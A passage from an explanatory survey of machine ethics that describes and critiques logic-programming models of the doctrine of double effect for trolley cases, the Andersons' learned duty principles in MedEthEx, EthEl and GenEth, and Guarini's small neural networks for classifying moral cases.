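- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The agent intends only the good effect.
- The good effect is at least as great as the bad one.

A standard example of the doctrine of double effect compares two bomber pilots. One destroys an arms factory and foresees that people living next door will die. The other bombs the same houses to terrify the enemy into surrender. Even if both kill the same number of people and shorten the war equally, the doctrine can permit only the attack on the factory, because the other pilot uses the deaths as a means.

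### Diverting the trolley and pushing a man

Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote a separate program for each trolley case. In the one they call Bystander, Hank can throw a switch that diverts the trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill a man. The program calls him John and contains the facts that he is human and on the side track. Hank must either watch or throw the switch. In simplified form, the rules are:

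- five dead ← watch
- trolley diverted ← throw switch
- one dead ← trolley diverted AND John on side track
- five saved by unintended killing ← trolley diverted AND one dead

This gives two scenarios, one for each action. The moral constraint is the same in all the cases that use the doctrine:

false ← five saved by intended killing

Neither scenario breaks it, so the program ranks both. It eliminates watching if another scenario saves the five with fewer unintended deaths. Throwing the switch kills one person rather than five, so Hank should throw it. If the numbers were equal, the program would eliminate throwing the switch instead, so it has a slight bias towards inaction.

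In Footbridge, Ian stands on a bridge over the track beside a heavy man, again called John. He can push John in front of the trolley, which will kill him and stop it. The rules for pushing are:

- John on track ← push John
- John stops trolley ← John on track AND John heavy
- one dead ← John on track AND John human
- five saved by intended killing ← John stops trolley AND John human AND one dead

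Pushing leads to the outcome the constraint forbids, so the program discards it at the third step. That leaves only watching, and the program never compares five deaths with one. A program that only counted deaths would have had Ian push.

Pereira and Saptawijaya also tried a version with both the man and a heavy rock on the bridge. The program chose to push the rock, which saves the five and kills nobody, so the program doesn't have a general rule against pushing things off bridges.

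### Six cases and a disputed one

John Mikhail and Marc Hauser independently put trolley problems to people from diverse backgrounds and found that most gave the same judgments, even though they couldn't explain which rule they were following. For each of the six cases, the table gives the majority's judgment on acting, as Mikhail reported it, and what the program chose when no harmless alternative was available.

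| Case | How the man dies | Majority judgment | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | The diverted trolley hits him on a side track | permissible | throw the switch |
| Footbridge | Someone pushes him, and his body stops the trolley | impermissible | watch |
| Loop Track | The side track leads back to the five, but his body slows the trolley | impermissible | watch |
| Man-in-front | He stands on a side track in front of a heavy object, which slows the trolley | permissible | throw the switch |
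| Drop Man | A switch drops him from a bridge, and his body stops the trolley | impermissible | watch |
| Collapse Bridge | A switch brings down the bridge he is on, and the bridge stops the trolley | permissible | throw the switch |

The programs' decisions conform to Hauser's and Mikhail's results, as Pereira and Saptawijaya report in *Computational Models of Morality*. This is weak evidence that the rules capture how people judge, because they knew the six judgments when they wrote the programs and defined an appropriate decision as one that most people would make. The match shows that they encoded those judgments correctly. A better test would run the programs on cases that hadn't guided the programming. Such cases were available, since Hauser's group used 19 trolley problems, according to *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017).

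The right answer to Loop Track is also disputed. The philosopher Michael Otsuka writes that most moral philosophers find it permissible to divert the trolley there, and he cites Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect to explain why. Kamm distinguishes acting *in order to* bring about a harm from acting *because* the harm will occur. Diverting the trolley onto an empty loop would be pointless, because it would come back round and hit the five. A man on the loop would stop it. On Kamm's view, someone can divert the trolley because it will hit him, without aiming to hit him. But if she pushes a man onto an empty loop, she does so in order to make the trolley hit him.

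To model this, Pereira and Saptawijaya redefined intentional killing to cover only placing a man on the loop. The program then recommends diverting the trolley if a man is already there, and watching if the loop is empty. They point out that a program can detect the difference between the two scenarios, because it must assume that someone throws the switch in both, but that someone also pushes a man onto the loop only when the loop is empty. This is a promising way to identify an agent's aim, though here the constraint still relies on a separate label for placing a man on the track.

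### Who decides what was intended?

Berreby and colleagues object that the program is "told" whether a killing is intentional. Someone who already understands the doctrine has decided each case and written the answer into the rules. They also object that each case needs a new program, and that the programs state how actions and outcomes are connected without a general account of causation.

The Bystander case supports them. If the programmer changed "unintended" to "intended" in the last rule, the program would forbid Hank from throwing the switch, even though the trolley, the tracks and John would be the same.

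The objection is too strong for the other five cases, at least as modelled for double effect. Those programs share two rules, under which a killing is intended if a human body stops or slows the trolley and unintended if an inanimate object does. In Collapse Bridge, the program therefore derives that the death is unintended from the fact that the bridge stops the trolley. This is a crude test of whether a death is a means, and it works only for trolleys. If Bringsjord's robot R1 switched off its patient's life support to provide organs for others, her death would be as clearly a means as John's in Footbridge. But her body wouldn't stop anything, so a programmer would have to write a new rule.

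The programs are closely fitted to their cases in another way. Another integrity constraint discards any scenario that doesn't reach one of the listed endings. In Bystander, the only ending in which the five survive requires a death on the side track. If John went home, throwing the switch would save everyone, but the program as printed has no such ending, so it would discard the switch and recommend watching the five die. One extra rule would fix this, but the programmer would have to notice it was missing.

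Berreby and her colleagues built an alternative in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which each consistent set of conclusions represents a possible solution. They describe the world without ethical terms and put the ethics in a separate layer. The description divides the tracks into numbered sections and specifies what must be true for an event to happen and what the event changes. Five people are on section 4 of the main track. If the agent pushes an onlooker onto section 2, the train hits him and stops there, and the program infers that this fatal crash prevented the one that would have killed the five.

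The ethical layer contains a general rule that an action is impermissible if it causes a bad event that prevents another bad event. This rules out the push. Throwing the switch also causes a fatal crash, on the side track, but that crash prevents nothing, because the five were safe as soon as the train left the main track. The program therefore permits throwing the switch, unless there are more people on the side track than on the main one, in which case a proportionality rule forbids it.

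This is a clear improvement, since one program covers both actions without a line specifying which death is intended. People still have to supply the moral starting points. Berreby and her colleagues define a bad event as one that violates a right, such as the right to stay alive, and measure how bad it is by the number of people involved.

### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Pereira and Saptawijaya moved in a similar direction in their later work, using counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose an agent acts to achieve a goal *G*, and the action has a harmful effect *E*. To find out whether the harm is a means, their program evaluates this statement:

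If *E* had not occurred, *G* would not have been achieved.

If the statement is true, the harm is a means and the action is impermissible. Otherwise, the harm is only a side effect. In Footbridge, the trolley would have hit the five if it had not hit John, so hitting him is a means. In Bystander, the five would have survived even if the trolley had missed John on the side track, so hitting him is a side effect.

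The test also works outside trolley cases. Saptawijaya and Pereira report applying it to the two kinds of bombing. If a care robot hides the refused pill in the patient's yogurt, the deception is a means, because she wouldn't have taken the pill without it. If the robot phones the nurse instead and the ringing annoys the patient, the annoyance is a side effect, because the nurse would have come without it.

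A program can't evaluate such statements just by applying its rules to the facts, because the facts include the event that is supposed not to have happened. Pereira and Saptawijaya adapted a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrate it with a forest fire. Lightning has struck, and the question is whether there would have been a fire without it.

1. Abduction: the program finds an explanation for what happened, such as a storm, and adds it to the facts.
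2. Intervention: it sets "lightning" to false and leaves everything else as it was, including the storm and the dry leaves.
3. Prediction: it derives the consequences again. There is no fire, so the lightning was necessary.

If the program instead explains the events with a storm and a barbecue, there is a fire even without the lightning. The answer therefore depends on which explanation the program selects.

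This is a weakness of the test as well as a feature. Berreby and colleagues discuss a standard puzzle in which Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, while Billy stands by to throw his own if she doesn't. Suzy broke the bottle, but it would have broken without her throw. The same can happen on the footbridge if a loose boulder is about to fall onto the track and would have stopped the trolley a second after John did. The five would then have survived even if the trolley had not hit John, so the test classifies hitting him as a side effect, although Ian pushed him to stop the trolley. A program that also ranked outcomes would probably still reject the push, but only because nobody would die if Ian just watched.

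The result of the test also depends on how *E* is worded. Ian needs John's body to stop the trolley, but he doesn't need John to die. If *E* is "John dies", the push passes the test, because the five would still have survived if John had somehow lived through the collision. If *E* is "the trolley hits John", the push fails. Philosophers have long argued about how closely a harm must be connected with a means to count as part of it. A programmer who chooses a description of the harm takes a position on this, so some of the original objection also applies to the improved method.

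Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* instead uses separate conditions for intention and means. The agent must not intend any bad effect and must not use one to obtain the good effects. Berreby and her colleagues merge these conditions because they hold that using something as a means amounts to intending it. The difference matters if Hank hates John and throws the switch partly to be rid of him. John's death doesn't help save the five, so a test for means alone would permit the action, but a condition on intention would not.

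To apply that condition, a program needs information about what the agent intends. This is hard to establish for Hank, but may be easier for a robot whose goals are written down where engineers can inspect them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord implemented four conditions and timed the program on them. They left for later work a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have been in the situation at all, and it is hard to say what that would mean for a robot.

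### Consequences, fixed principles and a closed world

Narayanan's verdict on abductive logic is that it lets a machine consider consequences, but depends on hardwired principles and a closed world.

Pereira and Saptawijaya's program derives an action's consequences before evaluating it, and can reject an action that looks harmless by itself. But it can derive only the consequences its rules describe. In the trolley programs every consequence is certain, so a switch never jams and a heavy man always stops the trolley. A care robot would have to deal with consequences that are only likely, such as a patient calming down if the robot waits an hour.

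The trolley programs also make the closed-world assumption. In the version of Footbridge with a rock, one rule implies that pushing an inanimate object onto the track kills nobody, so the program would recommend pushing the rock onto a worker whom the robot's sensors had missed. An oracle could help if something triggered a query to it, but none of the trolley programs uses one.

Pereira and Saptawijaya later relaxed the assumption in two ways. Their counterfactual program has a third truth value, "undefined", for possible assumptions that it has neither adopted nor rejected, though a statement with no fact or rule behind it still counts as false. They also describe a probabilistic version of Footbridge, in which jurors know only that a man from the bridge died on the track and that the defendant was on the bridge when it happened. The program estimates the probability that the defendant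 pushed him intentionally, based on whether the defendant was running and whether the bridge was slippery. It returns a guilty verdict only if that probability is at least 0.95. The method therefore doesn't require certainty about everything, but people still have to list which kinds of evidence matter.

The criticism about hardwired principles is true but less damaging here, because Pereira and Saptawijaya set out to build a toolkit for encoding whatever moral rules its users choose. Their programs can also adopt new rules while running. In one demonstration, a robot must defeat one of two guards, a giant spider or a human ninja, to rescue a princess. Its chance of surviving is rated 0.4 against the spider and 0.7 against the ninja. Under a "utilitarian" rule that requires a rating above 0.6, it fights the ninja. The princess then imposes a "Gandhi" rule against killing humans. This conflicts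 with the utilitarian rule, so the robot gives up the mission. When she adds a "knight" rule to save her at any cost, it fights the spider and loses.

The robot switches between these principles without reprogramming, but people wrote all of them in advance. It also cannot judge whether the princess's last rule is a good one to adopt.

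## Inductive logic in MedEthEx, EthEl and GenEth

People wrote all the moral rules in Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs. With inductive logic programming, people instead supply examples they have already judged, and a program works out rules that fit them. This is a form of machine learning, but its output is a logic program, so people can read the rules it learns.

Suppose nurses have said whether the care robot should call them after each of four missed doses:

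| Dose | Patient | Call a nurse? |
|---|---|---|
| vital | confused | yes |
| vital | lucid | no |
| unimportant | confused | no |
| unimportant | unresponsive | yes |

The cases marked "yes" are positive examples and the others are negative. The program starts with the most general rule, "always call". This rule covers all four cases, including the two negative ones, so the program specializes it by adding conditions. "Call if the dose is vital" still covers the lucid patient. "Call if the dose is vital and the patient is confused" covers no negative example, but it misses the unresponsive patient, who is a positive one. The program keeps this rule and adds another, "call if the patient is unresponsive", which covers her and no negative example. The program can now stop because the rules are complete (they cover every positive example) and consistent (they cover no negative one).

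The program could have learned different rules from the same examples. The rule "Call if the dose is unimportant and the patient is not confused" would also have covered the unresponsive patient, but a robot following it would call a nurse whenever a lucid patient skipped a vitamin.

### Scoring a refusal of treatment

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, began with a utilitarian program called Jeremy. The user rates how much pleasure or displeasure an action would give each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely that effect is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results for everyone affected. A reminder that is very likely to annoy the patient somewhat would count as −0.8. Anderson, Anderson and Armen explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006) that most ethicists think utilitarianism can permit violations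 of individual rights, such as killing one person to save several. The Andersons then turned to prima facie duties. This approach needs a way to decide which duty prevails when duties conflict, and they had a program learn how to do this.

The result was MedEthEx, an adviser for health workers. It deals with a single dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment and the health worker must either accept this or try again to change the patient's mind. The health worker has three duties: to prevent harm, to improve the patient's quality of life and to respect the patient's autonomy.

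Each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. Trying again to change the patient's mind always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the patient's decision scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands enough, isn't pressured by others and isn't influenced too much by pain, medication or irrational fears. The user answers questions about the case and the program converts the answers into scores, so the user doesn't have to know the scale.

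Anderson and her colleagues trained the program on four patients:

- A man with a probably fatal infection refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs.
- A patient with a virus refuses a drug that would only relieve some symptoms, because of false rumors that it is unsafe.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer.
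- A patient whose life has suffered because of a large growth on his face refuses simple, safe surgery. His doctor thinks he is depressed.

The table lists the scores in the order harm, benefit, autonomy. The last column is the right action's score minus the other action's score.

| Treatment refused | Try again | Accept | Right action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
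| Drug for symptoms | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| Chemotherapy | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| Facial surgery | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | try again | (0, 4, −2) |

These four differences are the positive examples. Swapping the two actions reverses every sign and gives four negative examples, such as (4, 4, −3) for the antibiotic. The program then looks for lower limits on the differences that let in all the positive examples and keep out all the negative ones. It learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these clauses is true, where Δ stands for the difference on a duty:

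- Δautonomy ≥ 3
- Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
- Δharm ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −2
- Δbenefit ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

In words, a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise she should accept it.

### What four cases taught the program

Sources differ on how many cases the dilemma allows. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, gives 16 and calls this "a very confined ethical universe". The original article gives 18, which matches its scoring system. A refusal can risk no harm, some harm or severe harm. It can mean losing no benefit, some benefit or a large one. It can also be fully autonomous or not, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases. The program trained on four of these, and its principle gives the right answer in the other 14, judged by the answers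 the team took from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from its own ethicist.

Most of this generalization needs no learning, because twelve of the cases follow from others by simple comparison. If a health worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal when the patient may die, she should also accept one when less is at stake, which covers eight more cases. If she should accept a poorly informed refusal that loses some benefit, she should accept one that loses nothing, which covers one more. If she should try again when the patient risks some harm and some loss of benefit, she should also do so when either is greater, which covers another three.

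The other two are refusals that aren't fully autonomous and risk some or severe harm but no loss of any other benefit. None of the four patients was in this position. The chemotherapy patient risked both harm and the loss of a benefit, so a clause that required both would have fitted the training cases equally well. The program left the benefit out of the clause because its designers built it to restrict as few duties as possible.

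Anderson and colleagues write that the principle supports Ross's view that violating the duty not to harm is worse than violating the duty to do good. However, the comparison depends on those two cases. The training examples showed that a small loss of benefit is not enough to justify another attempt, but none showed that a small harm alone is enough. The principle is plausible, since the team's experts agree with the program's answers in both cases, but the program did not learn it from their judgments about the four patients.

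### Why not give each duty a weight?

A simpler program would multiply each difference by a weight and add the results. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* says MedEthEx works this way, but the original MedEthEx article rejects weights as not expressive enough.

No positive weights for harm (*h*), benefit (*b*) and autonomy (*a*) fit all four patients' cases. The chemotherapy case requires 2*h* + 2*b* − 2*a* > 0, so *h* + *b* must be greater than *a*. The antibiotic case requires 3*a* > 4(*h* + *b*). Together they require 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible when *a* is positive.

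However, this depends on the scale. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores only one point more on autonomy than accepting one based on a false rumor, though the difference decides whether a doctor may let a patient die without arguing. If accepting the fully autonomous refusal scored 10 instead of 2, weights of 1.2 for harm, 0.8 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would give the right answer in all 18 cases. The Andersons' clauses have other advantages, since a doctor can read them and trace each one to a patient. But the scores, which people chose before the learning began, determine how complicated a rule the program has to find.

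### From adviser to robot

MedEthEx leaves the decision to a person, but EthEl, the Andersons' next system, acts on its own in caring for elderly people. It reminds a patient to take her medicine and, if she doesn't, decides whether to notify an overseer, usually a doctor. The Andersons reused the principle from MedEthEx and treated notifying the overseer as equivalent to trying again.

The overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do, the greatest good that taking it could do, and how many hours it would take for the harm to develop and for the good to be lost. As time passes, EthEl raises the scores for reminding and notifying and lowers the scores for doing nothing.

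Suppose missing a dose could do severe harm (2 on the scale) within ten hours, and the harm grows steadily. In a simple version, the current harm counts both for notifying and against not notifying, so the difference after *t* hours is 0.4*t*. If autonomy has the same scores as for a refusal that isn't fully autonomous, the principle favors notifying once the difference reaches 1, after two and a half hours. If the harm could only reach 1 in ten hours, the robot would wait five hours. For a vitamin with a small benefit, the difference never reaches the required 3, so the robot never notifies anyone.

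This is a good way to decide how long to wait. But the overseer's settings describe the drug, not the patient's reasons for refusing it, which mattered most in MedEthEx. The robot might report a patient for refusing a drug even if she had the same religious beliefs as the man who refused the antibiotic.

The Andersons also worked with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The trade news site AZoRobotics reported that the robot might insist that a patient take an essential medicine, or report her refusal to a human overseer.

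Their later eldercare robot uses a learned principle to choose everything it does, including when to recharge. In the slides by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, the robot has ten possible perceptions, such as "low battery", "refused medication" and "persistent immobility". From these it scores six actions on seven duties. In one example, every action scores 0 on three of the duties (preventing harm, immobility and lack of interaction). The scores on the other four are:

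| Action | Honor commitments | Maintain readiness | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The learned principle selects the reminder, the only action that honors a commitment, even though charging scores two points higher on readiness and seeking a task scores two points higher on doing good. A sum with equal weights couldn't choose between these three actions, since each adds up to −1.

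The design goes further than Arkin's governor, which only checks actions that another program proposes. Here the ethical reasoner also proposes the actions, so if it works properly, the robot takes no action that the reasoner hasn't examined. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, describe the approach in a simulated and a real robot, and suggest that the principle can also be used to justify what the robot does.

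Companion robots already do part of EthEl's job. Berlinger et al. (2026) describe ElliQ, a device built on language models that looks like a desk lamp and has a touch screen. It can keep track of its user's medicines without supervision and notify a caregiver if she isn't feeling well, but it cannot access her financial data even if she asks it to. The limit on financial data is fixed, but deciding when an ordinary complaint is serious enough to report requires the kind of judgment that the Andersons wanted to base on a learned principle.

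### GenEth and the missing feature

The Andersons chose the duties and scales for MedEthEx before training it. Their next program, GenEth, builds them up in a dialog with an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson (2014) demonstrate GenEth on a car that must decide whether to take control from its driver.

The ethicist starts with a driver who moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The car should leave her in control, and the ethicist lists three relevant features: avoiding a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. In the second case, a driver drifts in and out of his lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over. GenEth then adds a clause about staying in lane. In the third case, the driver is speeding to a hospital, so the ethicist adds features for the speed limit and for preventing harm to people. In the fourth, a driver with a bale of hay ahead and another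 vehicle close behind starts to brake. The ethicist extends the scale for harm from ±1 to ±2 to represent how serious this is.

GenEth can also detect when its list of features is inadequate. If two cases have identical scores but the ethicist has judged them differently, either one of the judgments is wrong or the cases differ in a way that the scores don't capture. GenEth then prompts the ethicist for a new feature or a wider scale. With the care robot, for example, two patients might refuse the same pill in the same state of mind, and a nurse might accept the first refusal but not the second. If she explained that the second patient had asked that morning to be pressed to take the pill, the designers would have found a feature they had overlooked.

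GenEth derived a principle with five clauses from six driving cases. One clause makes an action preferable if it is better at keeping the car in its lane (Δlane ≥ 1), regardless of its other effects. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and the car would steer back if it took control. The lane clause makes taking control preferable, but another clause, which favors preventing harm, makes leaving her in control preferable. GenEth defines two actions as equally good if each is preferable to the other, so the car could do either.

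Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything and that more would refine the principle. This problem is easy to fix, because if the ethicist enters the swerving driver as a new case, GenEth has to restrict the lane clause, for example with a limit on harm. But someone has to think of the child first, and a car using the principle before then would behave well only until it encountered a child.

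### The test against ethicists

To evaluate GenEth, the Andersons gave five ethicists what they call an Ethical Turing Test, with 28 multiple-choice questions about four kinds of dilemma: reminding patients about medicine, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched GenEth's. All five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 questions, and a majority agreed with it on the other 11.

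One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without her answers, the rate falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%, with individual ethicists between 75% and 89%. That is still well above the roughly 50% expected from random answers if each question offered two actions.

A more serious problem is that about 60% of the questions were cases on which GenEth had trained. The program always reproduces the verdicts in its training cases, because it adjusts its principle until it does. An ethicist's agreement on those cases shows only that she shares the trainer's judgment. This matters because the method depends on a consensus, but it isn't evidence that the principle generalizes. Only 11 questions tested generalization, and the overall agreement rate combines them with the training cases.

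The ethicists disagreed most about reconsidering treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx was built for. The Andersons had chosen medical ethics partly because they expected more agreement there than in other fields. They now think a machine is unlikely to handle this dilemma because it is so ethically sensitive. They also believe that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features could raise the agreement rate. That would remove misunderstandings, but it could also lead the ethicists to think in the program's terms. In addition, a robot in a patient's home won't have a description that points out what matters.

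### When the experts disagree

The Andersons' project site, Machine Ethics, sets out their method in four steps: find cases on which there is general agreement, identify the relevant features and duties, derive a principle that balances them, and install it in a machine. The method depends on this initial agreement, and the Andersons argue that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists disagree. They think agreement is likely in many areas where robots will work, because people find it easier to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another.

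Experts may agree on some cases. Few people, for example, would defend a robot that hid a patient's pill in her food. When experts disagree, GenEth can at least show whether they see different features, score the same feature differently or weigh the features differently, which could make a vague argument specific enough to settle.

However, a robot that must not decide whether to report a refusal still needs a default, like the case-based robot that finds no precedent.

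The experts may also be the wrong people to ask. Robohub polled its readers about Annie, an elderly woman who refuses the medicine her care robot has brought. It complained that such discussions usually consider only academics, engineers and lawmakers, although patients will decide whether to accept the robots. The Andersons also seem to have become more interested in public opinion, since their site lists a project, begun in 2020, on incorporating it in policy decisions.

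Agreement can also be limited to one place. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) cite studies finding that ethical requirements vary even between areas of the same region. They built an ethical reasoner, inspired by virtue ethics, whose "character" people can tune to suit the place where it works, and demonstrated it in a simulated eldercare robot. The Andersons' method could handle local differences by training a separate principle in each place, but every care home would then need its own panel of ethicists or, more realistically, of its nurses and residents.

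### Narayanan's criticisms

Narayanan makes three complaints about inductive logic: it needs binary features, it has trouble with missing values, and it can be biased.

The complaint about binary features doesn't fit the way the Andersons' programs score duties. MedEthEx uses a five-point scale, which gives nine possible differences for each duty, and GenEth widens its scales as needed. It is closer to the truth about the clauses, where each condition is a threshold that a case either meets or doesn't. In the EthEl example, the robot does nothing at 2 hours and 29 minutes, and a minute later it notifies the doctor. Any system that must act needs a threshold somewhere, but thresholds learned from four cases can be arbitrary. The training differences on harm were 0, 2 and 4 in size, so the program could have put the limit anywhere between 0 and 2.

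Thresholds can also produce contradictions in cases outside the original 18. In MedEthEx, a harm that counts for one action always counts equally against the other, so the difference between their harm scores is always even. Suppose a designer reuses the principle but scores trying again as +1 on harm and accepting as 0, with no benefit at stake and a refusal that isn't fully autonomous. The differences are (1, 0, −2), and the clause about harm favors trying again. With the actions swapped, the differences are (−1, 0, 2), which satisfies the second clause in the list and favors accepting, so the principle ranks each action above the other.

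Narayanan is right about missing values, because in this representation 0 means that an action neither satisfies nor violates a duty, and there is no separate score for "unknown". A nurse who isn't sure whether a missed dose is harmful may leave the score at 0. If the patient's refusal isn't fully autonomous and only a small benefit is at stake, MedEthEx will then advise her to accept the refusal, even though she should try again if missing the dose would do any harm. A designer could have the program try every possible value for the unknown score and ask for more information only if the advice changes, which it never does for a fully autonomous refusal. Anderson and Anderson leave probability to other parts of the robot, which have to estimate the scores before the principle can be applied.

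Bias is hard to avoid with so few examples. If the team had judged that a doctor should try again with the patient who believed the rumors, the program would have learned that even a small benefit justifies pressing someone. A single judgment can change the advice for every patient like him. The choice of duties also affects the advice. MedEthEx leaves out justice, the remaining duty in the medical theory it follows, so its advice doesn't account for whether one patient's treatment uses up resources that others need.

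However, people can see what the program has learned. A hospital committee could read the MedEthEx principle in a minute and trace any clause it objected to back to a particular patient. Anderson and Anderson chose inductive logic over a statistical method called a support vector machine largely for this reason. Reading the principle helps less with duties that nobody included, because they don't appear in it.

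### Learning exceptions for a chatbot

The Andersons' clauses only compare numbers, but much of ethics concerns how people and things are related. A nurse may discuss a patient's medicines with the patient's doctor but not with a neighbor, and a score for each action doesn't express this distinction well. Anderson and Anderson reply that ethical principles seem to need nothing more, as long as the list of features can grow. A designer may always be able to add a feature such as "respect for confidentiality", but a person or another program then has to work out its score from the relationships.

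In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Abeer Dyoub, Stefania Costantini and Francesca Lisi instead combine inductive learning with answer set programming, whose rules can express relationships and allow for exceptions. Their case study is a customer service chatbot. Companies' codes of conduct contain words like "honesty" and "confidentiality" but no detailed rules for applying them to a particular answer. A trainer therefore gives the system the facts of a case and an ethical evaluation of it. A learning program called ILED uses these and background knowledge to produce the missing rules, which the system adds to its existing knowledge.

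An invented example shows what such a rule might look like. The trainer marks as unethical an answer in which the chatbot recommends a product without mentioning a known safety problem, and as acceptable one in which the customer already knew about it. The system might learn:

unethical(answer) ← recommends(answer, product) AND has problem(product) AND NOT customer informed

The rule applies to any product with a known problem, because the background knowledge connects products with problems. Under the closed-world assumption, it also applies when the chatbot has no record that the customer was informed. Wrongly assuming that the customer was not informed is the safer mistake here.

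Dyoub and her colleagues argue that inductive logic suits ethics because it needs few examples and produces rules that people can understand. They cite an experiment in which participants couldn't learn a relational concept from the data themselves, but could apply it correctly once an inductive program had expressed it as a rule. This is better evidence than the usual claim that logic is readable, but it doesn't show that people can judge whether a rule is good. They report no test of the chatbot's ethical judgments. They want ethicists to approve any rules that a program generates, which would be practical for a few clauses but slow for a chatbot that keeps learning.

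Other researchers have tried different methods for the same task as MedEthEx. IEAI's *METHAD*, a prototype from the Technical University of Munich, was meant to advise doctors on ethical dilemmas in common clinical situations. The project tested reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and inverse reinforcement learning, in which it infers people's goals from their choices. With inverse reinforcement learning, doctors wouldn't have to score duties, but the program would also learn from choices they made because they were tired or short of beds.

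## A small neural network in Guarini's experiments

MedEthEx turned judged cases into clauses that people can read. A neural network also learns from judged cases, but it stores what it learns as numbers called weights. The network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. Input units hold the description of a case, hidden units combine its features, and an output unit gives the verdict.

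The simplest network has no hidden units. Suppose it judges killings, with 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. Each input *x*ᵢ is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and the output is Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. The weights start at random values, say 0.3 for "kills" and 0.1 for "to make money", so the network rates killing for money at 0.4, which is mildly permissible. People have labeled the case −1. The program then corrects every weight:

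change in *w*ᵢ = η × (target − output) × *x*ᵢ

The learning rate η keeps the steps small. If η is 0.1, the error of −1.4 lowers both weights by 0.14, and the output for the same case drops to 0.12. The weight for "in self-defense" stays the same because that input was 0. The program goes through the training cases repeatedly until the errors are small.

A network like this can only add up fixed contributions. But a third reminder to take a pill may be right for a forgetful patient and wrong for one who has made up her mind, and the reverse may hold for keeping quiet. No set of fixed weights gives all four verdicts. Adding a hidden unit that responds only when the robot reminds a patient who has made up her mind solves the problem, because a strong negative weight on that unit can outweigh the two features' separate contributions. Hidden units have no targets of their own, so the usual training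 method, backpropagation, works backwards from the error at the output. It assigns each hidden unit a share of the error based on the unit's connection to the output, then adjusts the weights leading into the unit accordingly.

### Reading a case phrase by phrase

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, was an early user of neural networks in machine ethics. At the AAAI's 2005 symposium, all the papers about implementation except his relied on logic, according to *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, a complaint by a researcher whose paper the organizers had rejected. Guarini wanted to learn about moral reasoning by modeling it, not to control a robot.

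Wallach reports that Guarini's first experiment used 22 training cases. Killing Jill was labelled "permissible" if Jack saved innocent lives and "impermissible" if he made a lot of money. Most cases came in two versions, with the names swapped.

In *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), Guarini describes a later network, the Moral Case Classifier, with 8 input units, 24 hidden units and one output. Every case has the form "agent, action, agent, motives, consequences", and in each one Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. There are six possible motives and eight consequences, and a case may include several of them. Guarini's chapter *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013) gives some examples. Jill may not kill Jack to make money, and Jack may not take revenge on Jill by allowing her to die. Jill may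 kill Jack to defend herself and the innocent when this saves many innocent lives.

The network is recurrent, which means that it feeds its own earlier results back into itself. It reads a case one phrase at a time, with each phrase coded as eight numbers. After each phrase, the program copies the 24 hidden values into 24 "context" units, which serve as a working memory for the next step:

hidden(*t*) = *f*(*W* × phrase(*t*) + *V* × hidden(*t* − 1))

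*W* and *V* are sets of weights, and *f* keeps the values within a fixed range. When the network receives "Jack" as the third phrase, the hidden values still depend on "Jill" and "kills", so the network can distinguish the killer from the victim.

Guarini trained the network in two ways. In straight training, the target output is 0 until the network has read the whole case. In subcase training, the network also learns to classify what it has read so far. For example, it might learn a verdict on a killing in self-defense before it reads that the killing saved many innocent people. Subcase training was always faster, and some networks could learn only this way.

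Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. The test matters because the network has over 200 weights and could have memorized the training cases. The article gives no overall accuracy or list of errors, but it reports that the network got the same verdict in all 33 test cases where someone kills and thereby gains freedom from an imposed burden, which was "impermissible". In all 33 where someone gains this freedom by allowing a death, the verdict was "permissible". These verdicts match the training labels, but the success is modest because the network had already seen four training cases of each kind and the test cases only recombine familiar phrases.

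### Dancy's suggestion

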